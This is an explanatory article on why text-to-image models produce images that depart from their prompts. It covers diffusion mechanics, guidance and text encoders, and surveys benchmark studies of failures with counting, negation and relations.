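# Text-to-image misalignment: why generated images depart from their prompts, and how the gap is measured and reduced

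## What does it mean for an image not to match its prompt?

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Text-to-image misalignment is a mismatch between what the prompt describes and what the picture shows. *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (2026) gives a typical example. The prompt described a pigeon with packages tied to its back, but the model produced a pigeon and some packages that weren't tied to it. In another picture, a candle that should have been inside a tightly sealed jar stood in an open one. Both pictures show the requested objects but not the relation between them that made each request unusual.

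OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (4 November 2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) gave a figure of a little over 3 billion in September. If only one image in a hundred missed its prompt, there would now be 40 million such images a week.

### Two gaps between an idea and a picture

Wang, Franzese and colleagues (2024), in *Information Theoretic Text-to-Image Alignment*, define the problem as a generated image failing to show the user's intentions "as expressed through natural text prompts". Misalignment here therefore means a mismatch between the image and what the user typed, even if the user had something more specific in mind. A grey pigeon is misaligned with the prompt "a white pigeon", but not with "a pigeon", even if the user imagined a white one. A workable test is to show the prompt and the image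 to someone who doesn't know what the user imagined. If that person can point to something that contradicts the prompt, the image is misaligned.

A prompt can also fail to capture what the user has in mind, and companies build tools to help with this. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT Images 2.5 in the API and ChatGPT* presents Sketch, a feature for drawing directly in the chat, and says that "Some ideas are easier to draw than describe." A longer prompt also helps, though each added detail is one more thing the image can get wrong.

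In practice the two gaps are easily confused. Someone who asks for a white pigeon and gets a grey one will usually reword the request, as if the wording had been at fault. Wang and colleagues group rewording with other tricks, such as trying different random starting points, and object that these tricks shift the alignment problem to users. Their objection seems right, because even if the sixth phrasing of a clear request works, the model still fails on the plain wording.

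In AI research more broadly, "alignment" means getting a system to do what people intend. Matching an image to its prompt is a small instance of this, and it is unusually easy to check because the user has written the intention down and anyone can look at the result.

### Misalignment and visual artifacts

An image can be flawed without being misaligned. Fused fingers, garbled lettering and a chair with an impossible leg are artifacts, which a viewer can see without reading the prompt. Whether an artifact is also a misalignment depends on the prompt. A six-fingered hand is just an artifact if the prompt was "a woman waving", but it is also a misalignment if the prompt was "a hand with exactly five fingers".

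Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Where, What, Why, and Importance*, had 112 annotators look for both kinds of flaw in 30,096 images from four recent generators (FLUX.2-dev, Z-Image-Turbo, LongCat-Image and SANA-1.5). The annotators drew a box around each flaw and labelled it. The images divide like this:

| | No artifact | At least one artifact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No misalignment | 25.1% | 35.5% |
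| At least one misalignment | 16.3% | 23.1% |

About 39% of the images contradicted their prompt somewhere, and about 59% had an artifact. If the two flaws were independent, both would appear in 23.1% of the images (39.4% of 58.6%), which matches the share in the table. Images without artifacts were therefore about as likely as images with them to contradict their prompt. These figures are pooled, and individual generators may differ, but they fit the view that misalignment and artifacts are separate problems.

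The percentages are less precise than they look. When 16 other annotators marked the test images again, their boxes agreed only moderately with the original ones. Agreement was 0.41 for misalignments and 0.28 for artifacts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and boxes must overlap substantially to count as a match. It is harder to agree on where a flaw is than on whether there is one, and when the flaw is a missing object, it isn't obvious where to draw the box. The average misalignment box covered almost ten times the area of the average artifact box.

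Zhang and colleagues then used these annotations to train a vision-language model (VLM) to find the flaws automatically. A VLM takes images and text as input and outputs text, so a researcher can give it a picture and ask whether the packages are tied to the pigeon. Researchers now use VLMs for much of the checking in this field and some of the correcting.

### How a prompt becomes an image

Most of the generators researchers study are diffusion models. To train one, developers take a captioned picture, add random noise to it, and have a network predict the noise from the noisy picture and the caption. They score the prediction by its squared distance from the added noise, adjust the network, and repeat this over a huge number of pictures at every level of noise, from light grain to pure static. This score doesn't measure whether the caption accurately describes the picture. The caption affects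 training only by helping the network predict the noise.

Generation runs the process backwards, from static to picture. Before generation starts, a text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each one into a vector (a list of numbers) that reflects the token's context.

Stable Diffusion, the best-known family of open models, took its first text encoder from CLIP. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for text and one for images, that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. Training moved the vectors of a picture and its caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. The text network can therefore serve as an encoder, and the two networks together can measure how well an image matches a prompt. The closer the image's vector is to the prompt's, the higher the "CLIP score". Google's Imagen instead used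 T5, a language model trained only on text. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) found that enlarging this encoder improved the match to the prompt much more than enlarging the image network did.

Next the program generates a field of random noise, determined by a number called the seed. The same model, prompt, settings and seed produce the same picture, apart from small differences between computers. A new seed changes the composition, and a prompt that failed may now succeed, so a single picture is weak evidence about what a model can do.

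The network then predicts the noise in the current image, and the program subtracts part of it, over many steps. The broad layout emerges in the early steps and fine texture in the late ones, so if the early steps leave no room for a second animal, the later steps rarely add one. Most models work on a compressed version of the image, called the latent. After the last step, a separate network, called the decoder, expands the latent into pixels.

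The prompt influences every step of generation, usually through cross-attention. The network computes a query vector for each region of the half-finished image and a key vector for each token of the prompt. It compares each region's query with all the keys and converts the results into weights that add up to one, then mixes information from the tokens into the region in those proportions. A patch near the centre might draw mostly on "pigeon" and a patch just above it mostly on "packages". Because the weights add up to one, a larger share for one word leaves less for the others. Several newer models instead match words to places in the image through a joint operation in which image regions and text tokens all attend to one another.

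### Classifier-free guidance and its price

A diffusion model run exactly as described above tends to follow its prompt loosely and produce poor pictures. The standard remedy comes from *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022). An earlier method steered generation with a separate image classifier, which developers had to train on noisy images. Ho and Salimans removed the need for a classifier by training one network to predict noise both with and without a condition. They used image categories, such as dog breeds, as the condition, while text-to-image models use the prompt. During training, they blanked out the condition at random. Blanking it 10% or 20% of the time worked about equally well, and 50% worked worse.

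At generation time the network makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference:

> guided prediction = prediction without prompt + *w* × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

The number *w* is the guidance weight. (Ho and Salimans define it as one less, so their 3 is a 4 here.) If one of the many thousands of numbers in a prediction is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, the prompt makes a difference of 0.10. With a weight of 1, the guided value is 0.30, the ordinary prediction. With a weight of 7.5, it is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95, far above both predictions.

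Within a step, guidance amplifies the whole prompt by the same factor, so it doesn't correct an imbalance between the prompt's parts. Suppose the word "pigeon" accounts for 0.10 of the difference at some spot and "tied" for 0.01. A weight of 7.5 turns these into 0.75 and 0.075, so "tied" still has a tenth of the influence of "pigeon".

Classifier-free guidance takes more computing time, since each step needs two runs of the network, and it reduces variety, so pictures generated from different seeds look more alike. In tests on 64 by 64 pixel images, Ho and Salimans raised the weight from 1.1 to 5, in the convention used here. The Inception Score, which rewards images that a classifier recognises with confidence, rose from 66 to 260. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, rose from 1.55 to 26.2, and lower is better.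 Each picture became a clearer example of its category, but the set as a whole matched the spread of real photographs less closely. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports the same loss of variety in Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the weight rises from 3.5 to 7.5, and offers a way to choose the starting noise that restores some of it.

Too much guidance also spoils the picture itself. Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Angle Domain Guidance*, show the dilemma with the prompt "A bathroom with a toilet and a bathtub", run repeatedly from one seed. At a low weight the picture does not match the prompt, and at a high weight its colours are garish and distorted. They also measured ordinary guidance in Stable Diffusion 3.5 at several weights, with captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs:

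| Guidance weight | CLIP score | ImageReward | FID (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.316 | 0.711 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 0.318 | 0.835 | 16.9 |
| 6 | 0.317 | 0.586 | 17.1 |
| 10 | 0.304 | −0.142 | 17.7 |
| 15 | 0.290 | −0.659 | 20.3 |

ImageReward is a model that imitates human judgements of an image, including how well it fits the text and how attractive it is. Up to a guidance weight of about 4, these figures fit the common description of guidance as a trade, in which a higher weight brings a closer match but lowers image quality. Beyond that, the CLIP score falls as well, presumably because a badly distorted picture no longer shows anything clearly.

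The guidance weight at which the decline begins depends on the model and on how the program takes its steps. Jin and colleagues allowed only ten evaluations of the network per image, which leaves little room to recover from an overshoot. With the older Stable Diffusion 2.1 at its default settings, *Geometry-Aware Diffusion Guidance via Curvature-Adaptive Tubular Correction* (2026) found that the CLIP score, which measures the match to the prompt, stayed almost flat from a weight of 10 to 50 and dropped only at 100. Image quality worsened well before then, with FID rising from 66.6 at a weight of 10 to 78.7 at 50 and 104.9 at 100, and colour saturation increasing at every stage. The FID values in the two papers are not comparable because they are based on different numbers of images.

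The colours become garish because guidance pushes values outside their usual range at every step, as in the example of 0.95. Jin and colleagues found that the numbers in the latent grow with the weight and that larger numbers decode to more saturated images. Their remedy changes the direction of the prediction while limiting its size. In Imagen, the pixels themselves reached the limits of their permitted range. According to *An overview of diffusion models for generative artificial intelligence* (2024), its developers rescaled the saturated pixels at each step and reported gains in both realism and the match to the text. Corrections like these make a higher weight usable but don't change the balance between "pigeon" and "tied".

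### Flow models, adapters and multimodal systems

Many recent generators are flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models. A flow model learns which way to move each value at each moment to turn noise into a finished image, often along a nearly straight path. Jin and colleagues note that flow and diffusion models are mathematically equivalent under some assumptions, and guidance works in both. Stable Diffusion 3.5, the model in the table above, is a flow model.

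Developers can change a generator after its original training by adding a small set of weights, called an adapter, and training it while the original model stays frozen. The most common type, LoRA, represents the change to a large grid of weights as the product of two thin ones. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 holds a million weights, while two thin grids, 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, hold only 16,000 in total. With an adapter, developers can test a remedy for misalignment using little compute and easily remove it.

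The most widely used image generators are now part of larger systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* describes OpenAI's Images 2.0, from April 2026, as a capability inside the company's broader platform, in the same workspace that people use for code and slides. Its thinking mode can reason and search the web, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation*, though OpenAI acknowledged that the model could still struggle with tasks that need a precise grasp of the physical world, such as origami instructions or the state of a Rubik's Cube.

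Such a system may remove noise as described above, generate an image autoregressively (piece by piece, much as a language model produces words), or combine the two. OpenAI did not say which applies to Images 2.0. Explanations of misalignment that point to cross-attention or guidance come mostly from open models such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX, whose internals researchers can inspect. It is uncertain how far these explanations apply to the systems that make most of the 4 billion images a week.

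## Which requests do models get wrong, and how often?

Researchers usually split a prompt into atoms, each an object, count, attribute or relation that can be checked on its own. "Two red apples on a round plate" has six atoms: the objects "apples" and "plate", the count "two", the attributes "red" and "round", and the relation "on". Models get some kinds of atom right almost every time and others hardly ever.

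### The kinds of failure

The simplest failure is a missing object. In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) asked OpenAI's image generator for a tomato on top of a pumpkin on a kitchen stool, with a fork sticking into the pumpkin. Only two of the ten images showed both the tomato and the pumpkin.

Models can also put an attribute on the wrong object, a failure of attribute binding. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "A miniature red sheep driving a white car", for which a model might swap the colours. Binding gets harder as the number of objects grows. For *WeGenBench*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked for five mariachi musicians, each with a different instrument. Even GPT-Image-2, the model behind OpenAI's Images 2.0, mixed up or dropped some instruments.

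Models also get counts wrong. When Marcus and colleagues asked for a pear cut into seven pieces, one image in ten had seven. Models can misplace objects even when the prompt is as short as "A couch on the right of a chair", an example from *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026). Another of its examples is "A horse riding an astronaut", a well-known test for reversed actions. An image of an astronaut riding a horse gets the objects and activity right but reverses the roles.

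Models get negation wrong by drawing something the prompt rules out. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "a desk without a lamp", which often produces a desk with a lamp. Lettering inside the picture can come out as gibberish, as did the captions DALL-E 2 added to pictures of Supreme Court justices playing baseball against the FBI.

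Images generated from longer prompts tend to miss details. Marcus and colleagues asked for an image of a donkey and an octopus holding opposite ends of a rope, the donkey with its mouth, while a cat jumps over the rope. All ten images contained a donkey, a cat, a rope and a many-legged creature, but none showed more than one of the relations correctly.

Finally, models get wrong some scenes that contradict common experience, such as "Goldilocks sleeps with four bears", from *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025). The model has to count to four and also depart from the story, which has three bears. In a similar example from Liang and colleagues, GPT-Image-2 drew a yellow-green tennis ball although the prompt specified a white one. That example is weaker than it seems, because the same prompt asks for visible yellow felt fibres.

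### The first systematic tests

Marcus and colleagues wrote 14 prompts to probe what they suspected were DALL-E 2's weaknesses, and generated ten images for each. Five of the prompts produced at least one fully correct image, but none produced ten. One correct image in ten is enough for an artist who can pick the best, but not for someone who needs a dependable system.

Fourteen prompts judged by the people who wrote them can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (Conwell and Ullman, 2022) describes a larger test of DALL-E 2 that concentrated on 15 relations, eight physical (such as "in", "on" and "tied to") and seven involving an agent (such as "pushing" and "helping"). For each relation, Conwell and Ullman made five prompts by drawing pairs at random from a list of 12 objects and agents, and they collected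 18 images per prompt, 1,350 in total. Then 169 people looked at grids of these images and selected the ones that matched the prompt.

On average, participants accepted 22% of the images as matching their prompts. The figure was 28% for relations with an agent and 17% for physical ones. "Touching" had the highest rate, at 42%, but this varied widely by prompt, with 87% for "a child touching a bowl" and 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". DALL-E 2 also had little trouble with a spoon in a cup but failed at a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman concluded that its successes probably came from training on many similar pictures, not from understanding "in" or "on".

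Random pairing produces odd requests, such as "a box on a knife", so the 22% describes mostly unusual scenes. Such requests are useful for testing whether a model can apply a relation to any objects, but the figure is a poor guide to how often ordinary users were disappointed in 2022.

In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with DALL-E 3, after slightly rewording 25 of the 75 prompts to satisfy OpenAI's content rules. Agreement was higher for every relation, rising from below 40% to above 80% for "on", "near" and "in".

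Fu and colleagues then reversed the roles in 30 prompts, so that "a tiger chasing a rabbit" became "a rabbit chasing a tiger". Agreement fell, most of all for "on", "in" and "chasing", but hardly changed for "near" and "touching", where swapping the objects doesn't change the meaning. Most prompts that combined two relations ("a spoon tied to a box, with the box near a cylinder") also did badly.

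Fu and colleagues favour the explanation that rabbits rarely chase tigers in the training pictures, but their evidence is weak. They used a language model to estimate how probable each prompt was as a sentence, and the correlation between this estimate and human agreement was only 0.09.

### FineGRAIN: 27 ways to fail

By 2025 it was clear that a single score for "following the prompt" combined very different abilities. Hayes and colleagues identified 27 failure modes from user complaints and wrote 25 to 30 prompts by hand to provoke each one. They used the prompts to generate more than 3,750 images with five open models. A person then marked whether each image showed the failure its prompt targeted. An image with the right colours but the wrong count could therefore pass a colour test.

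The table gives success rates for three of the models, as judged by people. The average covers all 27 modes.

| Failure mode | Flux | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour binding | 93% | 97% | 40% |
| Short text | 64% | 48% | 0% |
| Shape binding | 60% | 50% | 3% |
| Spatial relations | 50% | 23% | 10% |
| Texture binding | 43% | 63% | 23% |
| Negation | 25% | 46% | 46% |
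| Opposite of a normal relation | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Blending two styles | 5% | 10% | 3% |
| Counts or multiple objects | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Long text | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 51% | 40% | 21% |

None of the five models succeeded at counting or rendering long text. Colour binding, a common complaint about older generators, was nearly solved in every model except Stable Diffusion XL, the oldest of the five. The models were much worse at binding shape and texture than colour, so attribute binding isn't really a single ability.

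With only 25 to 30 prompts per mode, one image changes a score by three or four percentage points. Flux succeeded on 7 of 28 negation prompts and Stable Diffusion XL on 13 of 28, a gap that could be due to chance. A model that fails all 30 prompts could still have a true success rate of up to about 10%, though a rate that high is unlikely when five models all score zero.

The counting results also need careful interpretation. In a separate breakdown, Flux succeeded on 66% of prompts with one object, 10% with two and 3% with three. Yet Marcus and colleagues had observed that even DALL-E 2 almost always showed two or three requested objects. The results likely differ because Hayes and colleagues were much stricter. One of their prompts specifies "exactly two red apples and precisely three yellow bananas" on a plate, and an image with a fourth banana counts as a failure.

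### Why long prompts fail

A model can be good at every part of a prompt and still usually get the prompt wrong. Suppose each atom succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. A prompt with *n* atoms then succeeds completely with probability *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

> P(whole prompt correct) = *p*ⁿ

| Success rate per atom | 7 atoms | 10 atoms | 20 atoms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
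| 90% | 48% | 35% | 12% |
| 97% | 81% | 74% | 54% |
| 99% | 93% | 90% | 82% |

A model that gets each atom right 90% of the time will get a seven-atom prompt entirely right less than half the time. To get 90% of ten-atom prompts entirely right, it needs about 99% accuracy on each atom.

Atoms aren't really independent, and the whole-prompt success rate depends on how their failures overlap. If seven atoms each succeed 90% of the time, the rate is 90% when all the failures fall in the same images and 30% when no two fall in the same image. Assuming independence gives 48%.

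The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same as the prompt grows, but FineGRAIN's results for lettering suggest that it doesn't. Flux rendered 84% of three-token texts correctly, or about 94% per token. At that rate, it would get 56% of ten-token texts and 31% of twenty-token texts right, but it got only 40% and 4%. For lettering at least, a longer request adds chances to fail and makes each part harder.

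### GenOlympiad: prompts at the limit

Older tests can no longer separate the best models. On GenEval, a popular test of simple objects and attributes, scores rose from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90. In *GenOlympiad* (October 2026), Hu, Bell and Zheng therefore looked for prompts that current models can't handle. They wrote sample tasks by hand, had the language model Claude Opus 5 expand them into about 1,600 ideas, and filtered these down to 801 prompts on nine axes, with an average length of 199 words.

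Each prompt has its own grading program, with easy and hard questions. For example, one prompt calls for 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. An easy question is whether the image shows many dice, and the hard ones are whether there are exactly 23 and whether their top faces add up to 131. An image that fails any easy question scores zero. The strict score is the percentage of graded images that pass every hard question, while a relaxed score gives partial credit.

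For most hard questions, a vision-language model first marks the evidence on the image, for example by drawing a box around each die, and ordinary code then counts the marks. If the model can't mark the evidence properly after several attempts, the program leaves the task out of the score. The automatic answers matched the majority of three human annotators on 95% of 365 questions.

Google's Nano Banana Pro came first among the image models with a strict score of 23.9, and 40.0 on the relaxed score. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9 and 29.6. (Language models that drew by writing code did better than either.) These are the strict scores by axis, with OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 from 2025 for comparison:

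| Axis | Example | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | GPT-Image-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text fidelity | 12 lines of rhyme, each ending in "-ation" | 41.5 | 30.4 | 11.4 |
| Latent computation | 23 dice that add up to 131 | 38.1 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| Counterfactual instructions | The lowest-scoring football team celebrates its loss | 27.8 | 23.0 | 7.0 |
| Symbolic systems | The structural formula of a given molecule | 25.6 | 20.5 | 10.5 |
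| Long-range consistency | The same hat, clothes and rings in every comic panel | 24.4 | 9.8 | 2.6 |
| Quantity and precision | An exact number of objects or an exact angle | 17.1 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| Physical consistency | Water jets from different heights land in different places | 13.1 | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | A scene in three-point perspective | 11.2 | 18.4 | 1.3 |
| World knowledge | The correct time difference between two countries | 10.5 | 6.8 | 3.9 |
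| Overall | | 23.9 | 14.9 | 5.2 |

Both leading models are weak on world knowledge and physical consistency. Latent computation, where the model has to work out something the prompt doesn't state, is GPT-Image-2.5's worst axis but Nano Banana Pro's second best. Many of these tasks go beyond the plain mismatches in the 2022 tests. For example, if a prompt asks for the time difference between two countries, the model has to work out the answer, and anyone checking the image has to know it.

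Small differences between axes mean little. When Hu and colleagues ran GPT-Image-2.5 a second time, its overall strict score fell only from 14.9 to 14.2, but its score on symbolic systems fell from 20.5 to 13.5 and its score on world knowledge rose from 6.8 to 11.5.

Scores have risen across releases from OpenAI and ByteDance. OpenAI's models went from 5.2 (GPT-Image-1) to 6.0 (1.5), 10.2 (2) and 14.9 (2.5), and their text scores improved far more than their world knowledge scores. ByteDance's Seedream went from 3.0 for version 4.5 to 15.1 for version 5.0 Pro. Open models show no such trend. FLUX.1-dev and its successor FLUX.2-dev both scored 3.5.

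Part of the rise may come from how Hu and colleagues chose the prompts. They kept a task only if a panel of five models did poorly on it. The panel included GPT-Image-2 and Seedream 4.5 but not GPT-Image-2.5 or Seedream 5.0 Pro, so the older models were tested on prompts selected partly because they had failed them. Nano Banana 2, which scored 12.4, was also on the panel, so the gap between it and Nano Banana Pro may be exaggerated too. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may lower the panel's scores, and they generated new images for the final test, which removes only some of the effect. The increase from GPT-Image-1.5 to GPT-Image-2 is more reliable evidence because both were on the panel. OpenAI's newer Images 2.6 came out after the test.

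### Objects that should stay out of the picture

Two papers from November 2026 look at negation in more depth. Gautam and colleagues paired each negated prompt, such as a desk without a lamp, with a positive version, such as a desk with a lamp. They generated images for about 152,000 pairs with each of three open models, and for smaller sets with three commercial ones. Automatic detectors estimated how clearly the lamp, or its equivalent in other pairs, appeared in each image.

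In 8% to 19% of pairs, depending on the model, the object was clearly present both when the prompt asked for it and when the prompt excluded it. In another 9% to 25%, the negation only partly suppressed it. Models almost never drew the object only when told to leave it out. In most of the remaining pairs, the object was too faint for the detectors to judge even when the prompt asked for it, so these percentages don't give a complete failure rate.

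Negation is part of a wider problem in which something mentioned in the prompt appears in the image in a way the prompt doesn't call for. Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this over-realisation in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*. Asked for a coach "as fierce as a tiger", one model put a tiger on the team's emblem and banner. Huang and colleagues tested negation, figures of speech, things that a character only imagines, and things that should be hidden from view, such as the writing on a letter facing away from the viewer.

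Eight systems were tested on 698 prompts, and 41% to 73% of their images showed an object that the prompt mentioned but that should not have been visible. For simple negations, the three commercial systems made this mistake in at most 12% of images, compared with 34% to 64% for the open models. The commercial systems had no such advantage on hidden objects, where Google's original Nano Banana failed on 95% of images. Some failures are mild, such as a tiger on a banner, which doesn't contradict the prompt. If only images that stop making sense count as failures, the rates for figures of speech drop to between 7% and 28%.

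The two papers seem to disagree about commercial models. GPT-Image-1.5 and the original Nano Banana both did well on Huang and colleagues' simple negations, but they scored only about 0.09 in Gautam and colleagues' test. That test subtracts the detectors' score for the negated picture from their score for the positive one, so a perfect model would score 1. Differences between the prompts probably explain much of the disagreement. Huang and colleagues' template prompts rule out things like a horse in a bathroom, which no model would draw unprompted. Gautam and colleagues included harder cases, such as an "unlit" lamp or pyramids "hidden from view". Their detectors also gave the positive pictures an average score of only about 0.64, which limits how large the difference can be.

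Except for the simple negations, Huang and colleagues kept only prompts on which a Gemini model had already failed at least once. To check whether this filtering inflated the rates, they tested the systems on 397 real prompts from two public collections, chosen by wording alone. The systems still over-realised the prompt in 60% of images for negation, 51% for imagined things, 28% for figures of speech and 80% for hidden objects.

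### How often do ordinary requests fail?

Hu and colleagues looked for prompts that models fail, and they say the scores don't represent easy prompts. GPT-Image-2.5's strict score of 14.9 therefore doesn't mean that it fails 85% of the time in everyday use.

Counting results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. FLUX.2-dev has a strict score of 1.4 on GenOlympiad's quantity and precision axis, but in *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (2026), a November study of structural counting tasks, human judges passed 67% of the same model's images. They also passed 71% of Z-Image's and 92% of Qwen-Image-2512's. So although every model failed on FineGRAIN's counting prompts, that result no longer describes what open models can do with simpler counts.

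WeGenBench comes closer to ordinary use. Liang and colleagues, most of them at Tencent's messaging service Weixin, based the subjects of its 2,000 general prompts on what users request. They split each prompt into about nine yes-or-no checks and had a vision-language model answer them. GPT-Image-2, which scored 10.2 on GenOlympiad, passed 97% of the checks, as did Nano Banana 2. FLUX.2-dev passed 93%. Negation and counting were the weakest areas, and every model did better on short prompts.

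The compounding formula gives a rough failure rate per image from these figures. With nine independent checks, about 24% of images would fail at least one if the pass rate per check were 97%, and about 48% would if it were 93%. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues' annotators found a misalignment in 39% of images from four open generators, including FLUX.2-dev.

Requests for lettering fail more often. On 2,000 further prompts that specify text, usually around 22 characters, Seedream 4.5 did best, with 59% of the requested strings exactly right, followed by GPT-Image-2 with 57%. The scoring software sometimes splits a correct line in two and counts it as wrong, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher. GPT-Image-2's main problem is now extra text rather than gibberish. It produced 85% of the requested characters, but these made up only 52% of the characters in its images. Liang and colleagues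 attribute the extra text to automatic rewriting, which expands a prompt before the image model receives it.

Even WeGenBench is harder than everyday use. Liang and colleagues deliberately put 57% of its general prompts in the two highest difficulty levels, where a prompt has at least seven concepts and several constraints, or requires, for example, negation or counter-intuitive reasoning. Simple prompts such as "a pigeon on a roof" should fail far less often than one time in four.

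## Why do models ignore or scramble parts of a prompt?

Researchers have attributed these failures to the text encoder, the training captions, attention, the training loss, the starting noise and the first steps of generation. These explanations are compatible, but the evidence for some is much stronger than for others. They also bear on a larger dispute about whether developers can fix the failures one by one, or whether networks built on attention are poorly suited to counting, negation and spatial relations.

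### Text encoders that ignore word order

CLIP, Stable Diffusion's first text encoder, learned to match pictures with captions in large batches. For each picture *i*, training reduces this loss:

> loss for picture *i* = −log [ exp *s*(*i*, *i*) / Σⱼ exp *s*(*i*, *j*) ]

Here *s*(*i*, *j*) is the scaled similarity between picture *i* and caption *j*, and the sum runs over every caption in the batch. The loss is low when a picture is much closer to its own caption than to the others. Suppose the picture shows a horse eating grass. Probably few other captions in the batch mention both a horse and grass, so the encoder can find the right caption from the words alone, without using their order. It would need word order to reject "the grass is eating the horse", but hardly anyone writes such captions, so they almost never appear in a batch.

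Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested this account. They shuffled the words of the captions in two standard collections and had CLIP and similar models match captions with pictures. Most models did only slightly worse than with the original captions. In another test, the models chose between two captions made of the same words, where guessing gives 50%. CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time when the captions differed in which object had which attribute, 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs.

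These tests don't show whether the errors come from the text network or the image network. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) therefore tested the text network alone in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*. They trained a language model to reconstruct captions from the single vector that CLIP can use to summarise each one. If a decoder trained for this job can't recover who chased whom, an image generator that gets only the same vector probably can't either. The table shows how often the reconstruction was exact for the larger of two CLIP models, averaged over hundreds of captions of each type.

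| Type of caption | Exact reconstruction |
| --- | --- |
| An orange cat | 82% |
| A cat and a dog | 48% |
| A cat chasing a dog | 37% |
| An orange cat and a brown dog | 24% |
| A cat to the left of a dog | 18% |
| A cat that is not yawning | 8% |
| Two cats | 3% |
| Two cats to the left of four dogs | 0% |

Leaving aside counts and negations, the decoder recovered 28.5% of captions from this CLIP model. It recovered 93% from an encoder that Kamath and colleagues had trained to preserve the caption, so a single vector can hold enough information to recover most captions.

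The exact-reconstruction test counts turning "three shrimps" into "three of shrimp" as a failure even though the number is preserved, so the 3% for "two cats" overstates the loss. A bigger limitation is that Stable Diffusion receives a vector for every token, and these vectors may contain information missing from the summary vector.

### Newer generators do more of the parsing

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 combine CLIP with T5, which represents sentence structure much better. But in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found that these generators often don't need the information about structure. They replaced each word's vector with an average of its vectors from unrelated sentences where it had the same position. For "a red cube", they averaged the vectors for "red" from other sentences whose second word was "red". The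 averaged vectors encode each word's meaning and position, but nothing about the words around it.

A vision-language model then compared the resulting pictures with ordinary ones. For most models and test sets, the pictures made from averaged vectors were at least as good in 65% or more of the comparisons. The ordinary pictures were at least as good in 70% to 90%. Both rates count ties, including pairs in which both pictures are wrong, so they don't show that the pictures were correct. But the averaged vectors did about as well as the ordinary ones on GenEval, which scores each picture separately. The image network can apparently use word order to match adjectives to nouns.

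Lettering and long prompts were exceptions. The pictures from averaged vectors were at least as good 24% to 37% of the time for lettering and 42% to 57% of the time for long prompts. Spingarn and colleagues connect the lettering result to the way quotation marks change a word's vector.

The generators in this test all use a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL use an older design called a U-Net, and with averaged vectors they failed almost completely, scoring 0.2% and 4%. Spingarn and colleagues infer that U-Nets depend on the encoder to parse the sentence, but U-Nets may also cope badly with unfamiliar vectors. When the two designs were compared using the same T5 encoder, the transformer scored 68% and the U-Net 26%, which fits either explanation. Either way, a bag-of-words encoder better explains the failures of older generators than those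 of newer ones.

A model can misplace objects when it lacks information about word order. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained small transformers from scratch on simple pictures with captions such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". Some models used the T5 text encoder. Others used an arbitrary fixed vector for each token, plus a marker for its position. Both kinds learned the task. The T5 models produced the correct spatial relation in 81% of images, and the models with arbitrary vectors did so in 84%. Without the position markers, the second figure fell to 21%, because the network could no longer distinguish a red square above a blue circle from a blue circle above a red square.

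The T5 version had learned a shortcut. T5 blends information from the whole sentence into each word's vector, and the image network read the relation mainly from the vector of the second shape ("circle"). Masking the relation word had little effect. Inserting "the" before the second shape was enough to break the shortcut, cutting accuracy from 81% to 50%, while the version with arbitrary vectors stayed at 86%.

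This result is in tension with that of Spingarn and colleagues, whose transformers did well without any blending. A likely reason is that Wang, Fan and Pan's networks were trained on only a narrow range of captions, so a shortcut that worked for those captions was enough. Large generators are trained on far more varied wording. In PixArt-Sigma, a generator with ordinary training, Wang, Fan and Pan found spatial information in both the relation word and the object words.

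Blending may also weaken attributes that conflict with an object's usual appearance, as in "Earth is a purple planet". According to *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment*, the encoder's early layers keep such attributes, but its final output can lose them. Adding the first layer's output during the early steps of generation raised an automatic score of how well images match their prompts by up to 19.1 percentage points. The paper also supports its claim with a theorem that later layers can't contain more information about the prompt than earlier ones. Because the theorem allows the amounts to be equal, the evidence for a loss is the higher score.

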